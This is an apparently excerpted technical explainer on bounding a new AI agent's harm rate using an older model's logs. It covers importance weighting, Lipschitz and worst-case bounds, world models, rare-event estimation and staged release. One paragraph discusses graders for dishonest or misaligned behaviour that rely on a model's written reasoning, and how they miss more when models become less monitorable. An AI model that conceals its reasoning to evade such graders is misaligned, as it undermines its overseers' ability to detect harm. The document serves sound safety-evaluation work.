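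The results were weaker on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers, with average errors of 6.6 to 10.3 points. A simple check would have warned of these larger errors. The researchers compared each new answer's distance to the nearest labelled old answer with its distance to the nearest other new answer. On Chatbot Arena the two distances were about equal. On RewardBench 2 the old answers were nearly six times as far away, and they were more than twice as far away for 94% of the new answers. The point estimate doesn't reflect this extra distance, but an interval would be wider because of it.

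None of these experiments involved a rare outcome. A method that estimates a win rate to within three percentage points may or may not distinguish a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%.

If the developer measured distances between embeddings, labelling more of the old model's answers would shorten those distances only slowly. Xiang and colleagues estimate that the Chatbot Arena embeddings behave as if they had about 24 dimensions, so halving the distance to the nearest labelled case would take about 2²⁴, or 17 million, times as many labels. Halving a distance based on two quantities would take only four times as many.

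### Where bounds are still needed

Some harm never appears in the transcript. Suppose the new model empties a folder that a payroll program reads at the end of each month. The transcript ends with a message that the deletion succeeded, and the damage occurs two weeks later. When the model is run on logged contexts, the company doesn't carry out the deletion, so there is no later damage to observe. The matched correction includes such delayed harm only for actions that the old model took.

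The correction can also fail at a threshold the grader doesn't account for. If the file system makes deletions of more than thirty files permanent, the grader may pass a deletion of forty files as readily as one of thirty. Its error is then close to zero throughout the logs but jumps above thirty files. The company would measure a small Lₑ from its logs and get a narrow interval that misses the true rate. For such actions, it is safer to drop the grader and bound harm directly, using a Lipschitz constant from engineers who know how the system works.

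Graders can also become less accurate as the models they grade change. In the OpenAI study, the graders for dishonest behaviour relied on the new model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader that was accurate for the old model may therefore miss more of what the new model does, even when their actions look alike.

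The company can combine the two approaches by using the grader where it has evidence of the grader's accuracy and worst-case bounds elsewhere. Suppose 0.5% of the new model's actions use a tool that is new to the grader, and the other unsampled actions, 7.5% of the total, still do harm at most 4.75% of the time. Counting every action with the new tool as harmful gives an upper bound of 0.2% + 0.36% + 0.5% = 1.06%, which puts the model back above the limit.

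## Agents that take many steps

The office company's figures so far treat each tool call as a separate case. Suppose the company also wants to use the new model for jobs of about 50 calls, such as reorganising a department's files. In these jobs, the new model's own calls create many of the contexts it acts in, but the logs contain contexts that the old model created.

Reweighting one call at a time can underestimate harm when an earlier step affects the outcome of a later one. For example, in 99% of logged jobs, the old model backs up a folder and then deletes old files from it. In the other 1%, it skips the backup. Deleting does harm in 0.1% of jobs with a backup and in 20% of jobs without one. The new model never makes a backup but deletes files exactly as the old one did. An analyst who reweights one call at a time therefore gives every deletion a weight of 1 and estimates that 0.3% of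 jobs end in harm, when the true figure is 20%.

The analyst has to weight whole episodes instead. An episode's weight is the product of the importance weights of its T steps:

W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T.

A job without a backup has a weight of 100 for its first step (100% divided by 1%) and 1 for its second. A job with a backup has a weight of zero. The estimate is 1% × 100 × 20% = 20%, which is correct.

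### The worst-case bound for an episode

If the old model had always made a backup, no logged job would show what happens without one. An episode *leaves the logs* at the first step where the new model takes an action that the old model never takes in that context. Every later context has that action in its history, so the logs contain nothing like the rest of the episode. Just as Khan and colleagues split the one-step harm rate, the developer can split the share of episodes that end in harm:

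harm rate = P(harm and the episode never leaves) + P(harm and the episode leaves).

Episode weights identify the first term. The second can be anything from zero to the probability of leaving, so

P(harm, never leaves) ≤ harm rate ≤ P(harm, never leaves) + P(leaves).

These bounds extend the one-step worst-case bounds, and the upper bound is sharp for the same reason as in the one-step case. If the logs record when harm occurred, the developer can raise the lower bound by also counting harm that occurs in an episode before the new model first acts outside the logs.

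If an episode that is still within the logs has a probability h of leaving at each step, then

P(leaves) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

If the new model has a 1% chance of acting outside the logs at each step (h = 1%), about 39% of 50-step episodes will include at least one such action. The logs provide no evidence about how those episodes end, so the upper bound on the harm rate is at least 39%, even if the rest are safe.

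| Chance of leaving at each step | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 39% | 87% |
| 8% | 15% | 57% | 98% | almost 100% |

To certify a 1% limit for 50-step jobs without further assumptions, the company would need the new model to leave the logs less than once in 5,000 steps. At the 8% rate it measured for single calls, nearly every 50-step job would leave them. Even if the per-step rate h were 1%, and jobs that stay in the logs contributed 0.2 percentage points of harm, the model would meet the limit only if fewer than about one in 50 of the jobs that leave them led to harm.

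The formula assumes that every job has the same chance of leaving the logs. If departures cluster in a few unusual jobs, far fewer episodes leave than it predicts. The company should therefore count the episodes that leave instead of extrapolating from single calls.

### Episodes that stay within the logs

Chen and colleagues state that a single gap makes the two models' episode distributions *mutually singular*, meaning that some set of episodes has probability 1 under one model and 0 under the other. If that were right, the logs would be useless for evaluating any of the new model's episodes.

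The proof shows only that the new model sometimes produces episodes that the old model never does, namely those containing the missing action. The importance weight is undefined on these episodes but well defined on the rest. If the new model has a 1% chance of taking the missing action at each of 50 steps, the old model could have produced 61% of the new model's episodes, and the harm in those can be identified from the logs. The two models' distributions are mutually singular only if the new model is certain to take the action at some point. Longer episodes bring the distributions closer to mutual singularity. At the same 1% chance per step, only 0.004% of 1,000-step episodes would not contain the action.

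If the company took the claim of singularity literally, it would report an interval of 0% to 100% for the new model's harm rate. Using the episodes that stay within the earlier model's logs narrows the interval to 0.2% to 39.7%.

### How importance weights grow with length

Identification doesn't guarantee a usable estimate, because small differences between the models multiply. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the case where the step weights are independent and have the same distribution at every step:

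average of W² = (average of w²)^T,

where both averages are over the old model's logs. The average of W² is called the second moment. W itself averages 1 when overlap holds, so dividing the number of logged episodes by the second moment gives roughly the effective sample size.

Suppose the old model deletes in 10% of steps and the new one in 20%. The weights are 2 for a deletion and about 0.89 for anything else, and w² averages 1.11. Over 50 steps, the second moment is about 194, so 100,000 logged episodes are equivalent to about 515 equally weighted ones. Over 200 steps, the second moment exceeds a billion, and the same logs are equivalent to less than one episode. If every step instead involved the choice in the first version of the folder example, where the new model deletes four times as often, w² would average 2.05. The second moment would reach about 1,300 after ten steps and 4 × 10¹⁵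 after fifty.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared language agents on four benchmarks and found episode weights spanning roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

The expected episode weight equals the share of the new model's episodes that contain only actions the earlier model could have taken. But as with long replies, the average weight in a real log is usually close to zero, whether or not the new model takes other actions.

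### What a Lipschitz bound over several steps needs

The company could try to narrow the interval by assuming smoothness, as it did for single actions. It would have to assume that harm probability changes gradually, and also that similar actions in similar contexts lead to similar next contexts. Let K be the *growth factor*, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two episodes.

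Suppose the logs contain a job in which the old model moved thirty shared files to an archive and then updated the links to them. The new model moves forty files and then updates the links. The two jobs start 0.05 apart, L is 0.5, and the harm probability at each step of the logged job is 1%. The new model's first step then does harm with a probability of at most

1% + 0.5 × 0.05 = 3.5%.

After that step, the jobs may be K × 0.05 apart, so the limit for the second step is

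1% + 0.5 × K × 0.05 = 1% + K × 2.5%.

The sum of the two limits bounds the probability of harm at either step. The last column below extends this sum to 50 steps. It includes only what the Lipschitz limits add, not the harm probabilities of the logged job.

| Growth factor K | Limit for the second step | Limit for either step | Amount added over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25% | 5.75% | 5 points |
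| 0.9 | 3.25% | 6.75% | 25 points |
| 1 | 3.5% | 7% | 100 points by step 40 |
| 2 | 6% | 9.5% | 100 points by step 6 |

Over two steps, the bound remains informative at any of these values. Over 50 steps, it is informative only if K is clearly below 1, meaning that the environment shrinks differences. This happens in some tasks, for example when a nightly job restores a folder to a standard state. But an office system can also enlarge differences. If deletions of more than thirty files are permanent, deleting thirty files and deleting thirty-one lead to very different contexts, and K is large. Embedding distance can hide such jumps, as Liu and colleagues note for observations that differ only in a negation.

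The example also assumes that the new model's second action matches the logged one. But that action depends on what the model observes, so the Lipschitz assumption has to cover the model as well. *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) assumes separate Lipschitz constants for the environment, the reward and the policy. A language model may choose a different tool because of one changed word, which would make its Lipschitz constant very large.

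Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues (2012), in *Min Max Generalization for Two-stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by fixing the sequence of actions in advance. They then look for the worst outcome that the logged steps and the two Lipschitz limits allow. They prove that this problem is NP-hard even with two steps, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and they use faster approximations that give valid but looser bounds. With one action, the developer knows the unsampled case and only has to bound its harm, but at the second step the context is also unknown, so the calculation has to search all contexts that the first step could have produced. Chen and colleagues say that finding sharp bounds for whole episodes under smoothness assumptions is an open problem, and that multiplying one-step bounds won't solve it.

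### Assuming that the whole future is smooth

Computation is much easier if the developer makes the assumption about the *value function*, Q(z). A case z is a context together with an action, and Q(z) is the expected harm from that point to the end of the episode if the new model continues. If the developer counts only the first harm in each episode, Q(z) is a probability.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, assume that Q changes by at most η per unit of distance. If each logged case j has an upper bound qⱼ, then

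upper bound on Q(z) = the smallest value of qⱼ + η · d(z, zⱼ) over all logged cases j.

This has the same form as the one-step formula, but the anchors' values are now bounds too, because the logs record how the old model continued, not how the new one would. The method starts with high values and repeatedly replaces each qⱼ with the harm at that step plus γ times the bound for the next context, averaged over the actions the new model would take there. Each round tightens the bounds and keeps them valid, so the developer can stop at any time. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. A γ of 0.98 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 50 steps.

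The width of the final interval is at most

2η × (covering radius) / (1 − γ),

where the covering radius is the largest distance from any possible case to its nearest logged case. With η = 0.5 and γ = 0.98, guaranteeing a width of one percentage point requires a covering radius of 0.0002. For a single step, 0.01 would be enough.

And η is unlikely to be as low as 0.5. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) criticises the assumption of a Lipschitz value function because it "hides all the complexity" of diverging trajectories. Without further assumptions, the constant grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Tang and colleagues' own formula shows how this happens. For a policy that always takes the same action,

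η ≤ L / (1 − γK), provided that γK is below 1.

With L = 0.5 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives 4.2 for K = 0.9 and 25 for K = 1. If K is above about 1.02, it gives no limit. In a test with a simulator of HIV treatment, Tang and colleagues got a reasonable constant by reducing γ to 0.75, which corresponds to a horizon of about four steps. An agent may do its worst damage much later than that.

As with L, a developer can use the logs to rule out a value of η but never to confirm one. An η is too small if the upper bound falls below the lower bound at some logged case. The method also assumes that the context and action determine each outcome, so a developer would first have to replace individual harm labels with estimated probabilities.

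### Minimax value intervals

Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, don't require smoothness. The analyst supplies a collection of candidate value functions q and a collection of candidate weights w. The weights compare how often the two models reach each context-action pair, which avoids multiplying weights along an episode. For any pair of candidates, define

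F(w, q) = q(start) + average over logged steps of w · [harm + γ · q(next) − q(now)].

The bracketed term is the error in q's prediction at one logged step. If q is the true value function, this error averages zero for every logged pair, so F equals the true harm rate for any weights. If the candidate value functions include the true one, the true harm rate therefore lies between the lowest and highest values of F across the candidates. The analyst chooses weights that make the upper bound as low as possible and the lower bound as high as possible.

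The roles of w and q can also be swapped, so the interval is valid if either collection contains the truth. When the new model acts outside the logs, the true weights don't exist, because computing them would require dividing by zero. The guarantee then depends on the candidate value functions including the true one. If the interval's upper end is below its lower end, and sampling or computing errors aren't the cause, the candidates don't include the true value function.

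If the value function q can be any function, the bounds are no narrower than the worst-case bounds. Jiang and Huang prove this for a setting with full data on some contexts and none on others. Choosing a policy by its upper or lower bound is then the same as assuming that every unseen context gives the best or the worst possible reward, respectively, forever. For harm, these two assumptions give the two ends of the episode-level bound. Any narrower bound depends on the analyst's restrictions on q.

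In tests on CartPole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a cart, the interval often missed the true value when samples were small. Resampling the data to allow for chance error made the interval contain the true value in every run and widened it only moderately. The paper warns against using such intervals as they are in applications, because the assumptions can't be verified.

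A developer that didn't store the model's full input can use the bounds for sequences of actions that Zhang and Bareinboim derive in *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*. These bounds allow for both the incomplete record and the lack of overlap.

### Simulating the environment

A *world model* is a model trained to predict how an environment responds to an action. The developer trains it on the logs and then lets the new agent act inside it, so the agent doesn't touch any real files. Liu and colleagues built a world model for language agents. Their model generates each observation all at once, by gradually removing noise from a list of numbers, because when a model writes token by token, an early mistake can cause later ones.

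Liu and colleagues checked whether the method ranked agents in the same order as real runs did. Across six configurations, the rank correlation averaged 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.48 for the best of the five standard estimators. Five of the six configurations contained only five agents each, and these were mostly copies of one agent with 0% to 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. Telling such copies apart is much easier than telling a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the ranking and not the accuracy of the values, that errors can still build up between steps, and that they have no bound on the total error. They also didn't test agents whose behaviour lay fully outside the logs.

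A further problem for a developer worried about unsampled actions is that, even with a perfect world model, Liu and colleagues' target distribution is proportional to the product of the two models' action probabilities. They write that it is exactly the distribution of the new agent's episodes, but one step of their proof drops the old model's probabilities. In the folder example where the old model archives in 70% of cases and never deletes, the product gives 70% archiving, 30% asking and no deletions, although the new model deletes in 40% of cases. The software does draw its actions from the new agent, so deletions can occur in the simulation. But it also steers the simulated responses towards situations where the two models would act alike, which are the least informative about new risks.

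A world model is more trustworthy for estimating how often episodes leave the logs. Until an episode leaves, the old model could have taken every action in it, so the logs can contain examples of how the environment responds. The company could run the new model in the world model, stop each episode at its first unsampled action, and use the share of episodes stopped this way in the worst-case bound. This estimate still depends on realistic tool outputs, which OpenAI found harder to simulate in longer tasks, but it doesn't require predicting the consequences of actions that nobody has observed.

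### Searching the new agent's likely episodes

A developer with a safe copy of the environment can look for harm directly. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) introduces BOA, a search method that uses no logs from an earlier model. BOA explores different ways the new agent could respond to a prompt, carries out the tool calls, and has a grader judge the results. It extends replies four tokens at a time and increasingly favours the branches that look most dangerous.

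The search covers episodes whose probability is above a threshold, which is a chosen fraction ε of the average probability of text of the same length. The *safety score* is the share of the covered probability that belongs to safe episodes. If the covered episodes make up a share M of everything the agent does on that prompt, and S is the safety score after a complete search, then

M × (1 − S) ≤ harm rate ≤ M × (1 − S) + (1 − M).

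The last term is the worst case for the uncovered episodes, and it can be large. The threshold is a fraction, ε, of the average episode probability. A few very likely texts dominate that average, so the threshold can exceed a typical episode's probability, although Lin and colleagues describe it as a fraction of that probability. Suppose a reply contains 100 uncertain tokens, each a choice between one option at 80% and another at 20%. A typical reply is only about 1/100,000 as probable as the average, so a search with ε = 0.001 would leave out most of what the agent writes.

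Lin and colleagues tested four models on 72 prompts from a safety benchmark, with a limit of ten minutes per prompt. BOA found unsafe episodes on prompts that had looked safe when the model always chose its most probable token. Each score is the fraction of explored episodes that were safe, and the two safest models, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, averaged 0.53 and 0.52. These scores don't imply that half of ordinary use is harmful, because BOA searches for unsafe episodes and the prompts came from a safety benchmark. A third of the prompts were chosen because all four models had handled them safely, and the rest because at least one had not.

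The method relies on a correct grader and on tools that always respond in the same way, and like other grading methods it misses delayed damage. It would mainly help the office company raise the lower bound, which hardly moved under any of the Lipschitz assumptions. If the search finds a group of similar harmful episodes that make up 2% of the new model's responses to a kind of request that accounts for 60% of jobs, the harm rate is at least 1.2%, so the model fails the 1% limit whatever happens in its other episodes.

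## What to do when the interval is too wide

The office company's upper bound for single tool calls is 1.34% under the Lipschitz assumption with a margin for sampling error, and 1.06% with the grader and one unfamiliar tool. Both exceed the company's 1% limit, and more logs from the old model would barely change either figure. Collecting labels for the new model's unfamiliar actions is the best first step because it replaces an assumption with evidence. If that isn't possible or isn't enough, the company can restrict what the new model does. Further assumptions are easy to add, but they come last because they may be false.

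### Label a sample of the unsampled actions

If the company runs its new model on 20,000 logged contexts, it gets about 1,600 unsampled actions. It can draw 300 of them at random and find out what each would do, either by carrying it out in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of a customer's system, or by asking an expert who knows the system. If none of the 300 does harm, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of unsampled actions do. Unsampled actions make up 8% of all actions, so they add at most 0.08 percentage points to the 0.2 from sampled actions. The upper bound falls to 0.28%, compared with 1.18% under the Lipschitz assumption, and no longer depends on L.

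The 0.28% bound is calculated as if ρ and ψ1 were exact. If the company divides its 5% chance of error equally among ρ, ψ1 and the new labels, the bound rises to about 0.37%, still far below the limit.

Labelling a random sample of all the new model's actions would be much less efficient than sampling only from the region the logs don't cover. Of 300 labelled actions, only about 24 would come from that region, and the logs already cover the rest. If all 300 were harmless, that would show only that the total harm rate is below 1%.

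The company could manage with far fewer labels. It needs to show that less than 10% of unsampled actions do harm, and 29 labels are just enough if all of them come back harmless. A larger sample can still show this if a few of the actions did harm. If 3 of the 300 did, the upper limit would be 2.6% for the region and 0.41% for the total.

When the company can label only a few actions, it should start with the group that widens the interval most. Each group of unsampled actions widens the interval by its share of the new model's actions multiplied by the width of its own bounds. Under the Lipschitz assumption, that is 0.84 percentage points for emptying a department's folder and 0.14 for deleting forty shared files, so the company should start with the folders. Thirty harmless results there would lower the total bound to 0.72%, while thirty spread over both groups would lower it to 0.96%.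 After about 84 harmless results, the limit for emptying folders has fallen to 3.5%, the same as for deleting forty files, and the company should start sampling both groups equally. Within each group, it has to choose actions at random, because picking the most alarming cases helps find harm but gives a poor estimate of how often it occurs.

### When labels are hard to get

A sandbox can reveal some delayed harm. For example, the company can empty the payroll folder there and run the month-end payroll program straight away. But a sandbox can't show how a client would react to a leaked file, or what another company's software would do with a wrong order. Privacy agreements may also prevent the company from copying a customer's files or showing them to a reviewer.

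Experts can judge many of these cases, although they will miss some harms. If they catch 80% of the harms, the 1% limit from 300 harmless labels becomes 1.25%, and the total rises only to 0.30%. Actions that nobody can judge raise the total more. If they make up a tenth of the unsampled region, or 0.8% of all actions, and the company counts them all as harmful, the total is 1.07%. The company would then have to block those actions or find another argument for their safety.

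A stricter limit also requires more labels. If ψ1 were zero and ρ were 8%, the company would need about 2,400 harmless labels for a limit of 10 harms per 100,000 actions, and 240,000 for a limit of one per million.

### Estimating very rare harms

Researchers have developed methods for harmful outputs that are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight them:

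1. Compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference while the model runs. This makes harmful answers more likely.
2. Mix the altered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, so that the two don't drift too far apart.
3. Use a subset of the prompts to choose the settings that should give the least noisy estimate.
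4. Have a grader label each answer, and multiply each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

The last step uses the same importance weights as reweighting an old model's logs, but here the researchers choose the altered model that produces the data, so they can make sure it overlaps with the original. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A plain sample of 500 answers would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful and each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002, 500 answers give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000.

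Angell and colleagues' method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also showed why rare answers matter. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce a given behaviour. They estimate this probability for each test prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest. They assume that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent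 has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The forecast is then about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the highest probability, 34% of the forecasts were too low. They did not test what happens when users' prompts differ from the test prompts.

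*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that a developer could use without access to a model's weights or probabilities. The method generates artificial prompts and moves step by step towards those that draw more extreme responses, keeping track of how rare each step is.

| | Angell and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | Eshra and colleagues |
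|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | Harm probability for a given prompt | Highest probability, or chance of any harm, among many prompts | Share of artificial prompts that trigger extreme behaviour |
| Access to the model | Weights | Output probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Answers only |
| Prompts | A fixed list | A sample from those the model will meet | Produced with a second language model |
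| Tested on | Single replies from small models without step-by-step reasoning | Dangerous chemical and biological instructions, multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions | Overlong and repetitive answers |

The company wants an average over real requests, so the first method suits it best. It could apply the method to a random sample of logged prompts and average the results. The sample would have to be large, because small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of harm. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's harm probability from about one in a million to 19%. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of how often a behaviour will occur after release.

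Such estimates can also be dangerously low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in very small models. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could score better than a less biased one. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has reason to prefer overestimates to underestimates, and should treat an estimate of zero as a failed search.

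All these methods still need a way to recognise harm in the output. They can show how rarely an office agent would write a certain deletion command, but not what the command would do to the customer's files.

### Keep the new model within the logs

The company can prevent the unsampled actions instead of studying them. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three responses to gaps in the logs: forbidding every unsampled action, filling in the missing outcomes with predictions or worst-case values, and limiting how often a policy may take unsampled actions.

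The developer can forbid actions the old model never takes by setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest. In the folder example where the old model never deletes, the new model's 30% archiving and 30% asking become 50% each. The restricted model does harm in 0.5% of cases, and the logs fully identify this rate. The office company's rate would be about 0.22% if its unsampled actions were spread evenly over contexts. In contexts with no permitted actions left, the model could ask the user what to do.

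But the forbidden actions may be the reason for building the new model. Forbidding them did substantially worse than the alternatives in tests on image classification and credit-card data, and Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that it often removed the best actions. The developer also has to run the old model alongside the new one to check each action and, after several generations, would have to run every earlier model. A company that groups its actions can avoid this with simple rules, such as a maximum of thirty files per deletion.

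Sachdeva and colleagues recommend the third response, in which the developer chooses a cap κ on the unsampled mass and trains the new policy to stay below it. The mean importance weight is one minus that mass, so training can enforce the cap by keeping the mean above 1 − κ. This method needs no model of the missing outcomes, and it did well in both tests. With ψ1 at 0.2 percentage points and a limit of 1%, the company could set κ at 0.8%. It would then have to retrain the model and measure ψ1 again, because retraining would also change the model's other actions.

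### Release in stages

The company can also cap unsampled actions without training the model. Whenever the new model proposes one, the company can let it through with 5% probability and otherwise ask the user for confirmation. Unsampled actions then make up 0.4% of the total. If the confirmation questions are harmless, the harm rate is at most 0.6% even if every unsampled action does harm. The company can therefore begin this stage without a Lipschitz constant or new labels.

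The new model's own logs then supply the missing data. Out of 100,000 proposed actions, about 400 unsampled ones will go through. If none of them causes harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.75% for the region and 0.26% for a full release. The company should record the 5% in the logged probabilities and allow time for late complaints. It should also decide in advance when to look at the results, because stopping as soon as they look good lowers the actual confidence level below 95%.

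A random draw of customers is better than starting with the most willing, whose folders may be unusually tidy. Staged release could harm real users, in as many as 400 cases if the company doesn't stop early, so it suits mistakes that the company can repair, such as deleting a file that has a backup. If the damage would be irreversible, the company should keep the model in the sandbox or keep the action blocked.

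### Add an assumption: the peer-review study

Assuming monotonicity, for example that deleting more files is never safer, is often easier to defend than a value of L, but it may not help with the upper bound. Logs of thirty-file deletions would give only a lower bound on the harm rate of forty-file deletions. An upper bound requires a logged action at least as dangerous as the new one, and the new model's unfamiliar actions are often more extreme than anything in the logs.

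It helps more when the new model takes precautions that the old model never took. Suppose a quarter of the new model's unsampled actions are ordinary deletions preceded by a backup, and the old model never made backups. If a backup never makes a deletion more harmful, the harm probability of these deletions is at most the 1% of the logged deletions. They then add at most 0.02 percentage points to the harm rate instead of 2.

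*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* compares several assumptions on real data. Two computer science venues, a workshop with 95 papers and a conference with 8,450, had assigned reviewers partly at random to prevent them from arranging to review their friends' papers. The researchers used this randomness to estimate how other assignment rules would have performed. They measured quality by the reviewers' own ratings of their expertise.

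At the workshop, Manski's bounds were sometimes enough to show that expertise rose when the rule gave more weight to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's past work, and less to the reviewer's stated preferences. But with nearly all the weight on similarity, the rule chose many reviewer-paper pairs that the original system could never have assigned, and the intervals became wide even with added assumptions.

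Manski's bounds for the conference were too wide to be useful. Under monotonicity, the assumption that a better match on every measure never lowers expertise, the results indicated that putting little weight on text similarity would reduce expertise. The Lipschitz bounds indicated the same, but less clearly.

The researchers checked monotonicity on pairs of completed reviews. Only 28% of the pairs at the conference were comparable, meaning one match was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Of those, 76% followed the assumption. The exceptions don't refute monotonicity for average expertise, since individual ratings vary by chance, but they show it doesn't hold in every case.

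The Lipschitz bounds were useful even with constants of 30 to 100 because the missing pairs were very close to observed ones. At the conference, the median distance was 0.0011, so L = 100 allowed a typical difference of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 5. The office company's distances of 0.05 and 0.4 are much larger, so the company can't expect the same benefit. Khan and colleagues add that the study's bounds are weaker than necessary because it fits and bounds in one step.

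### Deciding with the interval that remains

The simplest rule is to release the new model only if the upper bound on its harm rate is below the limit. This rule is easy to audit, and it protects users if the assumptions hold. But it doesn't account for the harm the old model does while the new one is held back.

Manski makes a similar complaint about medicine, where researchers conventionally keep the existing treatment unless a statistical test rejects it. The convention allows a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly keeping the old one, regardless of how much each mistake would harm patients. Many harm limits are just round numbers, but a limit is easier to defend if the developer chose it by weighing how much harm each mistake would do.

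Manski prefers *minimax regret*. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best available option, and the rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the old model does harm at a known rate a, and the new model's rate lies between l and u, with a somewhere in between. If a share s of users gets the new model, the regret is at most s · (u − a) if the new model is as bad as possible, and (1 − s) · (a − l) if it is as good as possible. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

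s = (a − l) / (u − l).

The table assumes that the old model does harm in 0.9% of cases.

| Basis for the new model's interval | Interval | Share of users who get the new model | Highest overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.2% to 8.2% | 9% | 1.54% |
| Lipschitz, L = 0.5 | 0.2% to 1.18% | 71% | 1.10% |
| 300 harmless labels | 0.2% to 0.28% | 100% | 0.28% |

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) explains, for missing outcomes, that minimax regret gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment is better under every possibility, and otherwise splits people between treatments. A split also produces logs from the new model. But the last column shows that minimax regret can break a fixed limit. A company with a 1% limit could give the new model to at most 1.4% of users if it makes no assumptions, or 36% if it uses the Lipschitz bound.

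The calculation also counts only harm, so a developer would have to add the new model's benefits in the same units. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that, with sampling error, many different rules can minimise the maximum regret, so this criterion may not determine which rule to use. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret, which penalises large mistakes more, and finds that the best rule always splits users between the two models, however narrow the interval.

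### Falling back on the old model case by case

A developer can use the new model for some cases and keep the old one for the rest. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) look for the policy with the best worst-case result, using the existing policy as a fallback. The existing policy's worst case is its known result, so their method departs from it only where the alternative is better under every possibility the assumptions allow. Sampling error aside, the resulting policy can't do worse than the existing one if those assumptions are true.

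The office company could let the new model act whenever it chooses a sampled action and hand the other 8% of cases to the old model. The logs show how the old model did in those cases. If it did harm in 0.9% of them, the combined harm rate is 0.2% + 8% × 0.9%, or about 0.27%. The old model alone does harm in 0.9% of cases, and the new model alone has an upper bound of 1.18%, so the combination is better than either fully releasing the new model or rejecting it.

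Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether to release people before trial. The system always gives the same advice for the same facts, so its records contain no overlap. When the researchers gave a new violent crime a low enough weight, the method could safely classify more people as low risk. When they gave it a high weight, the method kept the existing scores. For the system's overall recommendation on bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change.

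The main objection to worst-case rules is that they favour the old model even when it is worse. Suppose that, in the cases where the new model would empty a department's folder, the old model does harm 5% of the time and the new one would do so only 1% of the time. The Lipschitz bound on the new model's harm rate in these cases is 21%, so the company keeps the old model and accepts an overall harm rate 0.16 percentage points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their safe policy may do much worse than the best one. They prove that this loss is limited by how much the data and assumptions leave undetermined, so narrower bounds also make the rule less cautious.

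The old model never empties these folders, so collecting more of its logs won't correct the mistake. A company that uses a worst-case rule should therefore keep testing the rejected actions in a sandbox, or allow a small random share of them where it can undo the damage.
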